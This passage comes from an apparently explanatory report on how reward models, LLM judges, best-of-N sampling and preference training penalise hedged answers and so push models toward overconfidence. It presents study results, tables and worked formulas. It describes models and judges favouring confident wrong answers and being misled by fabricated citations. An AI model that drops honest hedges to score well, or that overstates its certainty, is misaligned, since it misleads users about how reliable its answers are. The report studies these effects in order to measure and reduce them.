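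A reward model that neither rewards nor penalises hedges would not discourage honest ones, but it would also do little to discourage a chatbot from hedging everything.

### Gains and harm from editing stated confidence

In a separate experiment, Fein and colleagues applied the method to stated confidence. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They then measured how well that label correlated with whether the reward model had picked the correct answer. A well-calibrated reward model would favour high confidence on questions it got right and low confidence on the others. For this test they removed directions for the confidence labels, not the hedging direction.

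| Reward model | Correlation before | Half strength (α = 0.5) | Full strength (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 |

At full strength, the edit doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models, which had started with the highest correlations. Their response to the labels already carried useful information about correctness, and the full edit removed it along with the bias. Half strength avoided this drop, so a developer would need questions with known answers to choose the right strength for each model.

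Removing the hedging direction did not noticeably reduce general quality. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broad test of whether a reward model ranks better answers higher, was 70.1% both before and after. The edit also had some effect outside the short questions used to build it. It changed which answer scored higher in 257 RewardBench2 comparisons. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each of those answers expressed on a scale from 1 to 10, and the newly preferred answers averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones.

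The unchanged average is reassuring about side effects, but it also means that RewardBench2 barely detects the bias against hedges. Accuracy stayed the same whether the reward models heavily penalised hedges or mostly ignored them, so a developer who chose a reward model by its score on this benchmark would not notice the bias.

### Would the repair work in practice?

A reward model's behaviour on prepared pairs may not predict which real answers it selects. Fein and colleagues tried best-of-N sampling with 64 candidates per prompt, but only to test their repair for length bias. The repair reduced the link between length and score for all five models on everyday prompts, and slightly raised average accuracy on maths problems, from 62.1% to 62.8%. They did not run the same test for hedging, so there is no direct evidence that the edit would lead reward models to select more honestly hedged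 answers.

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted points for long answers. Compared with training without a penalty, the strongest penalty cut average length from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.25 to 0.41. Lamparth and colleagues suspect that the length penalty discouraged hedging, since hedges take extra words.

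Without the length penalty, training barely changed stated confidence or calibration, even though Skywork-Llama-8B heavily penalises hedged wording. A bias in the reward model therefore does not always carry over to the model trained on it. However, the training run lasted only 600 steps and only stated numbers were measured, so the wording of answers could have changed undetected.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a repair has removed a bias or shifted the pressure to another one. Finding out requires selecting or training with the repaired reward model, then measuring several traits of the resulting answers. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed had been checked in this way for confidence.

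*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights that turn a reward model's activations into a score, which for a single direction is mathematically equivalent to editing the activations. The method prepares corrections for seven traits, including confidence and hedging, and chooses which ones to apply to a new set of answers without knowing which answers people preferred. Across five reward models, combining several corrections raised accuracy by 7 to 18 percentage points on three benchmarks designed to expose superficial preferences. The researchers then used an edited reward model for best-of-N sampling and for training. They checked the resulting answers for quality, wordiness and sycophancy, but not for hedging or calibration.

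## Do language models acting as judges penalise hedged answers?

Most language-model judges favour unhedged answers, but a capable judge that can tell which answer is correct will usually choose it even if it is hedged. Wording matters most when two answers seem equally good or when the judge cannot check them.

Developers can tell a judge what to look for, which they can't do with an ordinary reward model. They can ask it to consider only factual correctness, give it a reference answer, and choose between pointwise and pairwise grading. All of these choices affect how much the judge penalises hedging.

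### The first systematic test

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, built a benchmark called EMBER by adding hedges or markers of certainty to answers without changing their claims. They took the 20 most common phrases of each kind from the chatbot expressions that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues collected. GPT-4o inserted the phrases, and people checked the results.

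The pointwise half of EMBER gave the judge a factual question, a reference answer and one chatbot answer, and the judge had to label the chatbot's answer right or wrong. The pairwise half gave the judge an instruction with one correct and one wrong answer, and it had to pick the correct one without a reference. Lee and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders because judges often favour whichever answer comes first.

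The pointwise columns below show how often each judge accepted correct answers from GPT-4. The pairwise columns show how often the judge chose the correct answer over a plain wrong one.

| Judge | Pointwise: correct answer plain | Pointwise: correct answer hedged | Pairwise: correct answer plain | Pairwise: correct answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
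| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

The paper describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that slightly favoured hedged answers in pointwise grading. But the paper's main table seems to swap that judge's figures for correct and wrong answers. The values shown here come from the separate results for each question set, and they include a small penalty for hedging.

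In pairwise grading, the judges that were least accurate without hedges also lost the most accuracy when the correct answer was hedged. Llama-3-8B lost 30 points and GPT-4o lost 5. When both answers were hedged, every judge's accuracy stayed within 4 points of its original level, so hedges did not simply confuse them. Judges also penalised markers of certainty, but less than hedges.

The pointwise penalties are harder to explain. GPT-4o was given the reference answer and still rejected many correct hedged answers that it had accepted in plain form. The wording of some of EMBER's hedges may be the reason. About 21% of them were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" or "Seems unlikely". A strict grader could read the first two as refusals to answer and the third as a denial of the claim. GPT-4o's penalty also fell from 19 points to under 7 when the answers it graded came from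 Bing's chatbot.

People doing the same pointwise task showed almost no penalty for hedging. Three groups of three annotators each judged 100 answers against the reference, and each group saw a different version of the answers. They were right 87.3% of the time on the plain and assertive versions and 87.0% on the hedged one. This fits the earlier suggestion that raters rely on tone mainly when facts are hard to check.

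Lee and colleagues also tried comparisons in which both answers, or neither, could be correct. Llama-3-70B chose the answer from the stronger of two GPT models 58.6% of the time when both wrote plainly. The rate fell to 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers. This 36-point drop is more than twice the same judge's drop when exactly one answer was correct, which suggests that hedges matter more when correctness doesn't settle the choice.

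### A penalty that vanished, and one that didn't

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested this more directly. They wrote a correct and a wrong answer to each of 320 short factual questions, and put each answer in a plain and a hedged form. Doing this in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, gave 5,120 items. The paper calls the unhedged answers "assertive", but they count as plain here because they are direct statements without markers of certainty. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, always saw the reference answer.

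A pilot with only five questions had shown a large penalty in pointwise grading. The judge accepted 19 of 20 correct plain answers (95%) and 12 of 20 correct hedged ones (60%). When Datta and Baitalik read the errors, they found that some sentence templates were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi, and that the judge could have misread them. They rewrote the templates in simpler language and added automatic checks for further problems.

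The penalty disappeared in the full benchmark, where the judge was right on 99.8% of both plain and hedged items. Its ten errors all came from three questions, and hedging did not cause them. Seven came from a question whose answer key treated "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon.

The repaired templates plausibly explain the change, but the full benchmark also had many more questions than the pilot, which could also explain it. Rerunning the five pilot questions with the new templates would have separated the two effects. The hedges were also milder than many of EMBER's. They used phrases such as "I think" and "probably", which a grader is unlikely to mistake for a refusal.

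The pairwise results were very different. The judge had to choose the more correct answer or declare a tie:

| Comparison | Plain answer won | Hedged answer won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Plain wrong against hedged correct | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were correct, the judge should have declared a tie, but it chose the plain answer over the hedged one in all but four cases. It chose a wrong plain answer over a correct hedged one only twice.

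The judge declared a tie in 89% of the comparisons between wrong answers, which suggests that it was not simply favouring confidence. Similarity to the reference may also explain its choices, since a plain correct answer looks more like the reference than a hedged one does, while neither of two wrong answers matches it. Datta and Baitalik also think that short factual questions favour concise answers close to the reference. Still, when the judge chose between two wrong answers, it picked the plain one about four times as often as the hedged one, although the hedged one is less likely to mislead a reader.

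Datta and Baitalik's test was narrow because it used only one small judge, which had the answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges given deliberately swapped reference answers often failed to follow them when the answers conflicted with what the judges had learned in training. Such conflicts should have been rare in Datta and Baitalik's test, because its references were correct answers to short factual questions.

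### Why pointwise and pairwise grading disagree

A judge's slight preference for plain answers over hedged ones can have no effect when it marks each answer as correct or incorrect, but can determine the result when it compares two answers. Suppose a judge would give a correct plain answer 9 points out of 10, a correct hedged answer 8, and a wrong answer 2. If it marks anything above 5 as correct, it accepts both correct answers. If it compares those two, it picks the plain one every time, though it would still easily prefer a hedged correct answer to a plain wrong one. Datta and Baitalik found almost exactly this pattern.

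Their result shows that a yes-or-no verdict with a reference answer can hide a small penalty for hedging. A judge that grades on a finer scale could reveal that penalty, and many training pipelines use such scales, including the one for LLM-jp-4. The result therefore doesn't show that pointwise grading is safe for hedged answers in general.

In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) found that all seven open models they tested scored hedged answers lower than unhedged answers with the same content. They wrote answers to 100 job-interview questions and used GPT-4o to help reword them without changing the content. The hedged versions contained phrases such as "I think", "perhaps" and "sort of". The models graded the answers one at a time on a five-point scale, without a reference answer. Hedged answers averaged 2.61 and unhedged ones 3.28.

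The written reasons suggest that the judges inferred competence from the wording of the answers. Llama 70B credited the candidate with deep understanding or exceptional competence in 5 of 11 interviews with unhedged answers, and in none of the 11 with hedged answers. But an interviewer may reasonably want a candidate to sound confident, so some of this penalty could come from the judges treating confidence as one of the criteria. Kharchenko and colleagues also chose hedges that would not suggest a lack of knowledge, so the study tests hedging as a manner of speaking more than as an expression of honest doubt.

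### Confident errors against hesitant truths

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They took 500 items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had a language model rewrite the wrong answers to sound absolutely certain and the correct ones to sound uncertain. They showed the judges both answers, without a reference answer, and told them to focus on factual correctness.

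Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time (5 errors out of 500), Gemma 4 26B 92.8% (36 errors) and the open model gpt-oss-120b 92.4% (38 errors). Yin and colleagues did not report accuracy on the same pairs before the rewriting, so some of these errors may come from gaps in the models' knowledge.

The test may also have been easier than it sounds, because these judges probably knew most of the answers. TruthfulQA had been public for years, and the misconceptions it covers are well known. Some of the correct answers may also not have contained a real hedge. The paper's printed example of a correct answer is that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death, with no expression of doubt.

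Invented evidence misled the same judges far more than a confident tone did. In a companion test, the wrong answers cited fake studies and the correct ones cited nothing. Claude's accuracy was 78.8%, gpt-oss-120b's 71.2% and Gemma's 51.0%, which is close to guessing. A citation gives the judge an apparent reason to believe a claim, which a word like "indisputable" does not.

*JudgeBiasBench*, a benchmark from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, covers a wider range of judges. It contains 351 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. A model rewrote the better answer to sound less assertive and the worse one to sound more so. A second model then removed pairs in which the rewriting seemed to have changed which answer was better. The researchers counted how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong:

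| Judge | Correct verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.3% |
| Four models fine-tuned for grading | 26.3% to 68.4% |

Prometheus-7B had the highest rate of flipped verdicts, even though it was fine-tuned to grade answers. Two recent Skywork reward models flipped only 6% to 7% of their verdicts, although reward models from the same series had heavily penalised hedges on short answers. The difference may be because tone counts for less in longer answers.

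The low rates at the top of the table probably overstate the effect of tone, because judges are inconsistent and any rewriting can change a verdict. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from correct to wrong, but 291 changed from wrong to correct. A strong bias would make nearly all the changes go from correct to wrong, as it did for GPT-3.5-turbo, which had 1,087 changes in that direction and 118 in the other.

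### Asking the judge to ignore tone

Yin and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the effect of tone without retraining the judge. One was a warning in the prompt, which explained that confident answers can be false and told the judge not to penalise phrases like "I'm not sure". The other was self-review: the judge examined its first verdict for signs of the bias and then decided again. They compared both with an external critic, a smaller model that other researchers had trained to detect four different biases. The table shows accuracy when the wrong answer sounded certain:

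| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-review | External critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 91.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 91.6% |

The warning and the self-review each removed about half of the errors made by the two weaker judges. Claude had almost no room to improve. The warning takes less computation, since self-review needs extra passes through the model. It also worked better against fake citations, correcting 62 of Claude's 106 errors, compared with 28 for self-review. In many of the cases that self-review did not correct, Claude identified the citation as fabricated but still judged its first verdict unbiased.

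Earlier attempts to reduce the penalty had mixed results. Lee and colleagues added a sentence to Llama-3-70B's prompt warning that markers of confidence or doubt might be deceptive. In pairwise grading, the penalty for hedging the correct answer fell from 16.5 points to 14.2 with this warning, and to 7.7 when the judge was asked to reason step by step. In pointwise grading, however, the penalty rose from 3.0 points to 4.3 with the warning and to 13.6 with step-by-step reasoning. The warning may have backfired because it made hedging itself seem suspicious, whereas Yin and colleagues explained in their prompt that a hesitant answer could still be right.

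Even if a warning made the judge ignore tone completely, the judge would still have no reason to prefer an honestly hedged wrong answer to a wrong answer stated without hedging.

### When the judge cannot check the answer

Datta and Baitalik's judge had the answer key, and Yin and colleagues' judges probably knew most of the facts. Judges often have neither advantage. They also disagree with people more on ordinary chatbot answers than on purpose-built tests. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that the best judge matched the human verdict in 90.0% of comparisons on LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately tricky pairs. The figure was 74.2% on a sample from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers to their own questions. Differences in taste must explain part of that gap, but tone could still determine the verdict in many comparisons.

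A more capable judge may not help if it lacks the necessary information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) had a judge look for errors in text based on an article. Without the article, the judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences as wrong. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect sentences) was 0.565, where 0.5 is guessing, and rose to 0.769 with the article. Stronger judges did not close the gap. The paper did not vary tone, but it shows that a judge may be poor at telling what is true when it has no source.

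Smaller judges give some indication of what happens when a judge doesn't know the answer. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had judges with 3 to 14 billion parameters choose between a neutral explanation of a true answer and a forceful argument for a false one. The judges sometimes chose the false answer, often with high confidence. However, the forceful side could add arguments as well as a confident tone, and the study didn't test a neutrally worded false answer for comparison.

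The better evidence comes from EMBER's pairwise results, where the judges that were worst at recognising the correct answer also relied most on wording. None of these studies tested a strong judge on hedged and plain versions of factual answers that it was known to be unable to check. But the tests with two correct answers come close, because the judge can't use correctness to choose between them, and in those tests the plain answer nearly always won.

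Preferring plain answers can be a sensible strategy for a judge with no other information, because hedged answers were wrong more often in *Wrong with Confidence*. But to maximise accuracy, such a judge should choose the plain answer every time, even if the difference is tiny. If plain answers were right 55% of the time and hedged ones 50%, this policy would reject every hedged answer compared with a plain one, including the half that were correct. With many candidates, at least one is likely to be plain, so a judge that breaks ties in favour of plain answers could remove nearly all hedges while hardly improving accuracy.

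## How much hedging does a given preference remove?

Even a slight preference for plain answers can remove most hedges if selection is strong enough. Two exact formulas give the amount removed. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved both in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to explain why training on human preferences makes models agree with users' mistakes. The proofs hold for any behaviour, so they also apply to hedging. The hedging figures in this section are worked examples with invented inputs, not measurements.

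Both formulas use covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. A behaviour becomes more common when answers that show it tend to score higher, and rarer when they tend to score lower. Biologists use a similar result, the Price equation of 1970. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) explains that this equation links the change in a trait's average to the trait's covariance with reproductive success.

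### Preference training

In preference training, a number β, the training pressure, sets the balance between scoring well and staying close to the base model. For a single question, the best solution multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. It follows that

change in hedging rate = Cov(g, e^(βr)) ÷ Z

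- g is 1 for a hedged answer and 0 for any other, so its average is the hedging rate.
- Cov is the covariance over the base model's answers to the question.
- Z, the rescaling factor, is the average of e^(βr) over the same answers.

Suppose the base model hedges 30% of its answers to a question, and the reward model subtracts a fixed penalty c for a hedge but otherwise scores all answers the same. A plain answer has weight 1 and a hedged one has weight e^(−βc). If βc = 1, the hedged weight is 0.368 and Z is 0.3 × 0.368 + 0.7 = 0.810. The covariance between hedging and weight is 0.3 × 0.368 − 0.3 × 0.810 = −0.133. Dividing by Z gives a change of −0.164, so the hedging rate falls from 30% to 13.6%. It falls to 5.5% if βc = 2 and to 2.1% if βc = 3.

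Because the result depends on β times c, strong training can turn a small bias into a large effect. The 9% bias against hedged texts that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found in human comparisons corresponds to a penalty c of about 0.18. That penalty would reduce hedging from 30% to 26% with β = 1, and to 7% with β = 10.

In practice, some hedges score better than others, so the average penalty may not predict whether hedging rises or falls. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong training, rare answers with very high scores can determine the result. For example, suppose every plain answer scores 1. Nine in ten hedged answers score 0, but one in ten scores 3, perhaps because it explains the reason for the doubt. Hedged answers average only 0.3, and at β = 0.5 the hedging rate falls from 30% to 26%. With stronger training, at β = 2, it instead rises from 30% to 71%, because training concentrates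 on the few hedged answers that score 3.

The formula describes an ideal in which training can adjust the answers to each question separately and runs until it reaches the best solution. Real training changes weights that all questions share, and it usually stops earlier. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring selection during real training by quantifying which training pressures make a trait more common.

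### Best-of-N sampling

For best-of-N sampling, the formula describes the actual procedure rather than an ideal:

change in hedging rate = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here U is an answer's reward quantile, the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than it does. An answer in the middle of the ranking has U = 0.5, and the very best has U = 1. The derivation takes four steps, in which E means the average over the base model's answers:

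1. Draw N answers. Each is equally likely to win, so the chance that the winner is hedged is N times the chance that the first answer is hedged and wins.
2. The first answer wins if the other N − 1 all score no higher, which has probability U^(N−1). The new hedging rate is therefore N × E[g × U^(N−1)].
3. Some answer always wins, so the same expression without g must equal 1: N × E[U^(N−1)] = 1.
4. The old hedging rate is E[g]. By step 3, this equals N × E[g] × E[U^(N−1)]. Subtracting it from the new rate leaves N times the covariance.

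The proof assumes that no two answers get the same score. If a judge gives equal scores, the formula works only after the ties are broken, for example by adding a tiny random number to each sampled answer's score and computing U from the adjusted scores.

Now suppose a judge rates all the answers to a question as equally good, breaks the tie by ranking plain answers above hedged ones, and chooses at random among the plain ones. A hedged answer can then win only if all N samples are hedged. With a 30% hedging rate, the chance of that is 0.3^N, which is 9% for two samples and 0.8% for four. The strength of the preference makes no difference, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Datta and Baitalik's judge behaved almost exactly like this when both answers were correct.

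Selection removes fewer hedges when answers also differ in other ways that affect their scores. Suppose hedging carries a penalty of 1 and the other differences are random, with the spread that the Bradley-Terry formula implies. A plain answer then beats a hedged one 73% of the time. Best-of-N leaves 16.4% of answers hedged at N = 4 and 14.9% at N = 8. The share never falls below 13.6%, the same figure as for preference training with βc = 1. If the scores followed a bell curve instead, the share would keep falling towards zero as N grew, because hedged answers would become ever rarer among the highest scores.

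Shapira and colleagues tested whether differences in reward predict the direction of change, using agreement with users' mistakes as the behaviour. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. They then ran best-of-N with a different model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. They caution that the reward models may have been responding partly to style, including reduced hedging, rather than to agreement itself.

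### Repeated pruning

Pruning can remove hedges gradually, even when each round has only a moderate bias. The change in one round has a simple form, which *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) derives for training with a pass-or-fail reward:

change in hedging rate = p(1 − p)(a − b) ÷ overall survival rate

Here p is the hedging rate before the round, a is the share of hedged answers that survive, and b is the share of other answers that survive. If 30% of answers are hedged, and 40% of these survive compared with 60% of the others, the overall survival rate is 54%. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × (−0.2) ÷ 0.54 = −0.078, so the hedging rate falls to 22.2%.

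If the survival rates stay the same, each round multiplies the ratio of hedged to unhedged answers by two thirds. Four more rounds reduce the hedging rate to 16.0%, 11.3%, 7.8% and 5.3%. The five rounds together remove more than four fifths of the hedging, though a developer who checked any single round might consider the bias tolerable.

### When plain answers become less reliable

A lower hedging rate does not by itself tell us how badly selection misleads readers. For that we need to know which answers lose their hedges. Consider a model that faces two kinds of question:

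- On 70% of questions, it is right 90% of the time and never hedges.
- On the other 30%, it is right 50% of the time and hedges in 80% of samples. Its hedged and plain answers to these hard questions are equally likely to be right.

The model's hedges are useful, since they appear only on questions where it is right half the time. Now add the tie-breaking judge, which can't tell right answers from wrong ones and picks a plain answer whenever there is one:

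| Samples per question (N) | Answers that are hedged | Unhedged answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that carry a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 13.2% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 15.3% | 43.6% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 18.1% | 27.9% |
| 8 | 5.0% | 20.5% | 11.4% |

With one sample per question, unhedged answers to easy questions make up 70% of all answers, and unhedged answers to hard questions make up 6%. A tenth of the easy ones and half of the hard ones are wrong, so wrong unhedged answers make up 7% + 3% = 10% of all answers, and the error rate among unhedged answers is 10 ÷ 76 = 13.2%. With eight samples, a hard question gets a hedged answer only if all eight are hedged, which happens 0.8^8 = 16.8% of the time. Unhedged answers to hard questions then make up 25.0% of all answers, and half of them are wrong. With the 7% from easy questions added, the error rate among unhedged answers rises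 to 19.5 ÷ 95.0 = 20.5%.

Overall accuracy is 78% in every row, because the judge replaces hedged guesses with plain guesses that are just as likely to be right. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see no change, but a reader would lose most of the warnings. If readers take a hedge to mean a 50% chance of being right and a plain answer to mean 100%, the Brier score worsens from 0.160 to 0.207.

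### Selection within a question and across questions

Best-of-N chooses between answers to the same question, so the tie-breaking formula has to be applied to each question separately before averaging. In this example, 24% of answers are hedged before selection, and 5.0% are hedged at N = 8. Applying the formula to the 24% average would give only about 0.001% (0.24^8), because the average doesn't reflect how concentrated the hedges are on the hard questions.

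Two models that both hedge in 30% of their samples can have very different hedging rates after selection, depending on how the hedges are spread across questions. If a model hedges in 30% of its samples on every question, best-of-four with a judge that breaks ties in favor of plain answers leaves 0.8% of answers hedged. If it hedges in every sample on 30% of questions and never on the rest, the same procedure leaves 30% of answers hedged, because the judge never has a plain alternative to a hedged answer.

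The formula for preference training gives the same result. For a yes-or-no behaviour such as hedging, Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's rate on that question. The change is largest when the model hedges in half its samples and zero when it hedges in all or none. In real training, though, the model could learn from other questions that plain answers score better, and then drop a hedge it had used in every sample. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, so it preserves such hedges more dependably.

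Selection also can't introduce hedges that the model never writes. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* points out that a reward can't promote anything with zero probability, because it never appears in the samples. The models that Yona and colleagues tested in 2024 didn't hedge unprompted, so even a judge that valued honest doubt would have had no hedged answers to choose.

Unlike best-of-N, filtering across questions compares answers to different questions and can discard a question entirely. For the model that always hedges on 30% of questions, best-of-N can't remove any hedges, but the five pruning rounds described earlier would still reduce the hedged share of a dataset to 5.3%.

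Suppose a filter removes every hedged answer from the example with easy and hard questions, with one sample per question. The error rate among the remaining answers is still 13.2%, because the filter drops hedged guesses rather than replacing them with plain ones. But the share of hard questions in the dataset falls from 30% to 8%. A model trained on this dataset would have few hard questions to learn from and no examples of how to express doubt about them.

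Filtering answers with one cutoff on a reward model's raw score adds another problem. Liu and colleagues explain that human comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same question, so adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one question would not change any predicted choice. A cutoff applied across questions can therefore depend on offsets that the training data never determined. It could remove or keep most answers to hard questions, along with their hedges, for reasons unrelated to how well they were written.

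Some pipelines combine both kinds of selection. LLM-jp-4's preference pairs came from answers to the same question, but the best answer also had to pass a fixed cutoff. If a judge scored every hedged answer below the cutoff, a question with only hedged answers would produce no pair, whereas selection within the question alone would still have preferred a hedged answer.

### Separating deserved from undeserved losses

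If the selector can recognise correct answers, part of the fall in hedging is justified, because hedged answers tend to be wrong more often. The fall is unjustified to the extent that hedged answers are selected less often than equally correct answers without hedges.

Suppose that, on a hard question, the model is still right half the time and hedges 80% of its answers, but its plain answers are now more reliable than its hedged ones. The selector triples the weight of right answers and cuts the weight of hedged answers to a third:

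| Kind of answer | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged and right | 35% | 35% |
| Hedged and wrong | 45% | 15% |
| Plain and right | 15% | 45% |
| Plain and wrong | 5% | 5% |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, while the hedging rate falls from 80% to 50%. To find out how much of this 30-point fall is deserved:

1. Calculate the hedging rate among right and wrong answers before selection. It is 35 ÷ 50 = 70% for right answers and 45 ÷ 50 = 90% for wrong ones.
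2. Combine these rates with the accuracy after selection: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 90% = 74%. This is the hedging rate one would expect if selection had changed only the mix of right and wrong answers.
3. The fall from 80% to 74% is deserved, and the remaining fall from 74% to 50% is undeserved.

So 6 points are deserved and 24 are not. Starting the calculation with the change in wording instead gives 9 and 21, so the preference against hedges accounts for most of the loss either way. A selector that ignored wording would have left the hedging rates at 70% among right answers and 90% among wrong ones. Here they fell to 44% and 75%. The fall to 75% does more harm because it removes warnings from wrong answers.

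This calculation needs only answers labelled as right or wrong and as hedged or not, but it works best within a single question or among questions of similar difficulty. A filter might favour easy questions for another reason, such as their topic. That would lower the hedging rate even among right answers, and the calculation would make this look like an effect of wording. The tests of reward models and judges avoid this problem by comparing versions of the same answer with and without a hedge.

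A selector that is good at recognising the truth can also make an honest hedge too cautious. Suppose it always finds a right answer if there is one among eight samples, each with a 50% chance of being right. The selected answer will be right 99.6% of the time. If it begins "I'm not sure, but I think", that hedge matches the model's chance of being right on a single attempt but greatly understates the reliability of the answer the reader receives.

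## Do reranking and pruning make answers more overconfident than the base model?

Reranking can make answers more overconfident than the base model's when the selector favours confident answers but can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. When it can, selection may improve calibration because more of the selected answers are right. Searches of the research literature found no direct test of which effect is larger with an ordinary reward model or judge.

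Such a test would be easy to run. Researchers would sample many answers to each question from one model, have a reward model or judge pick the best of N, and compare the results with N = 1, the base model without selection. They would record how often the selected answers hedge, how often they are right, and how well the hedges match the errors. Accuracy matters because less hedging can be justified if more of the answers are right.

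Earlier best-of-N experiments looked at other traits. Fein and colleagues tested length, and Shapira and colleagues tested agreement with users' mistakes.

### An experiment with a confidence bonus

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*. They studied AI agents that report their confidence before acting and may act alone only if it is high enough. They ran best-of-N selection in 540 configurations to see whether this arrangement inflates confidence.

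They gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, 100 tasks with checkable answers: 40 maths problems, 30 factual questions and 30 programming tasks. N ranged from 1 to 32. Each answer's confidence, r, was the geometric average of the probabilities of its tokens. The selector then picked the answer with the highest score:

score = −(r − y)² + bonus if r ≥ threshold

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. The bonus ranged from 0 to 4, and the threshold was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

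Suppose the threshold is 0.7. A wrong answer with confidence 0.5 scores −0.25 and a wrong answer with confidence 0.8 scores −0.64, so without a bonus the less confident mistake ranks higher. A bonus of 1 for confidence above the threshold raises the more confident mistake to 0.36, which puts it above even a correct answer with confidence 0.6, which scores −0.16.

| Selection rule | Brier score (lower is better) |
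|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 0.55 |
| Best of 32, no bonus | 0.27 |
| Best of 32, largest bonus | 0.39 |
| Best of 32, control that ignores correctness | 0.60 |

Without a bonus, selection halved the Brier score. At N = 32, the Brier score was 41% worse with the largest bonus than without one. Many of the selected answers had confidence just above the threshold. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below 0.7, 65.8% of the answers selected with a bonus had confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% of single samples.

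The harm from the largest bonus had an effect size of 1.10, meaning the average change was 1.10 times the spread of the changes across tasks. When Lovén and colleagues repeated the whole experiment on two other models, the effect size was 0.76 for Gemma 2 9B and 1.06 for Yi 9B. The improvement without a bonus, which had an effect size of 1.31 on Qwen, also appeared in both models.

Even with the largest bonus, the selected answers had a better Brier score (0.39) than the base model's answers (0.55), so the bonus reduced the benefit of selection but did not reverse it. The researchers originally planned to test whether the Brier score worsens steadily as N grows, which would have compared the selected answers with the base model's. They disclose that they replaced this test with a comparison of bonus sizes at N = 32.

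The selection score also included the correctness of each answer, which an ordinary reward model has to estimate. The control in the last row of the table removed this advantage by replacing the Brier term with −r(1 − r), which is highest when confidence is close to 0 or 1. The selected answers had an average confidence of 0.958 and a slightly worse Brier score than the base model's. This comes closest to showing that selection increases overconfidence, but the control favours extreme confidence by design. A typical reward model probably falls between the original score and the control, since it can identify some correct answers but is also biased towards confidence.

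Another weakness is that confidence was measured as the average probability of every token, including formatting and reasoning. This average was a poor guide to correctness even before selection, since every Brier score in the table is worse than the 0.25 that stating 50% for every answer would give.

Lovén and colleagues first tried asking the model to state its confidence. But it gave 100% in 93% of the selected answers and 95% in the rest, which left almost no variation to study. They did not measure hedged wording, so their results can't show whether selection removes it.

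### When the selector always favours confidence

The same paper proves (Proposition 40) that some selectors must increase miscalibration on questions where the model's chance of being right, p, is below the confidence threshold. The calibration gap of an answer with confidence r is (r − p)².

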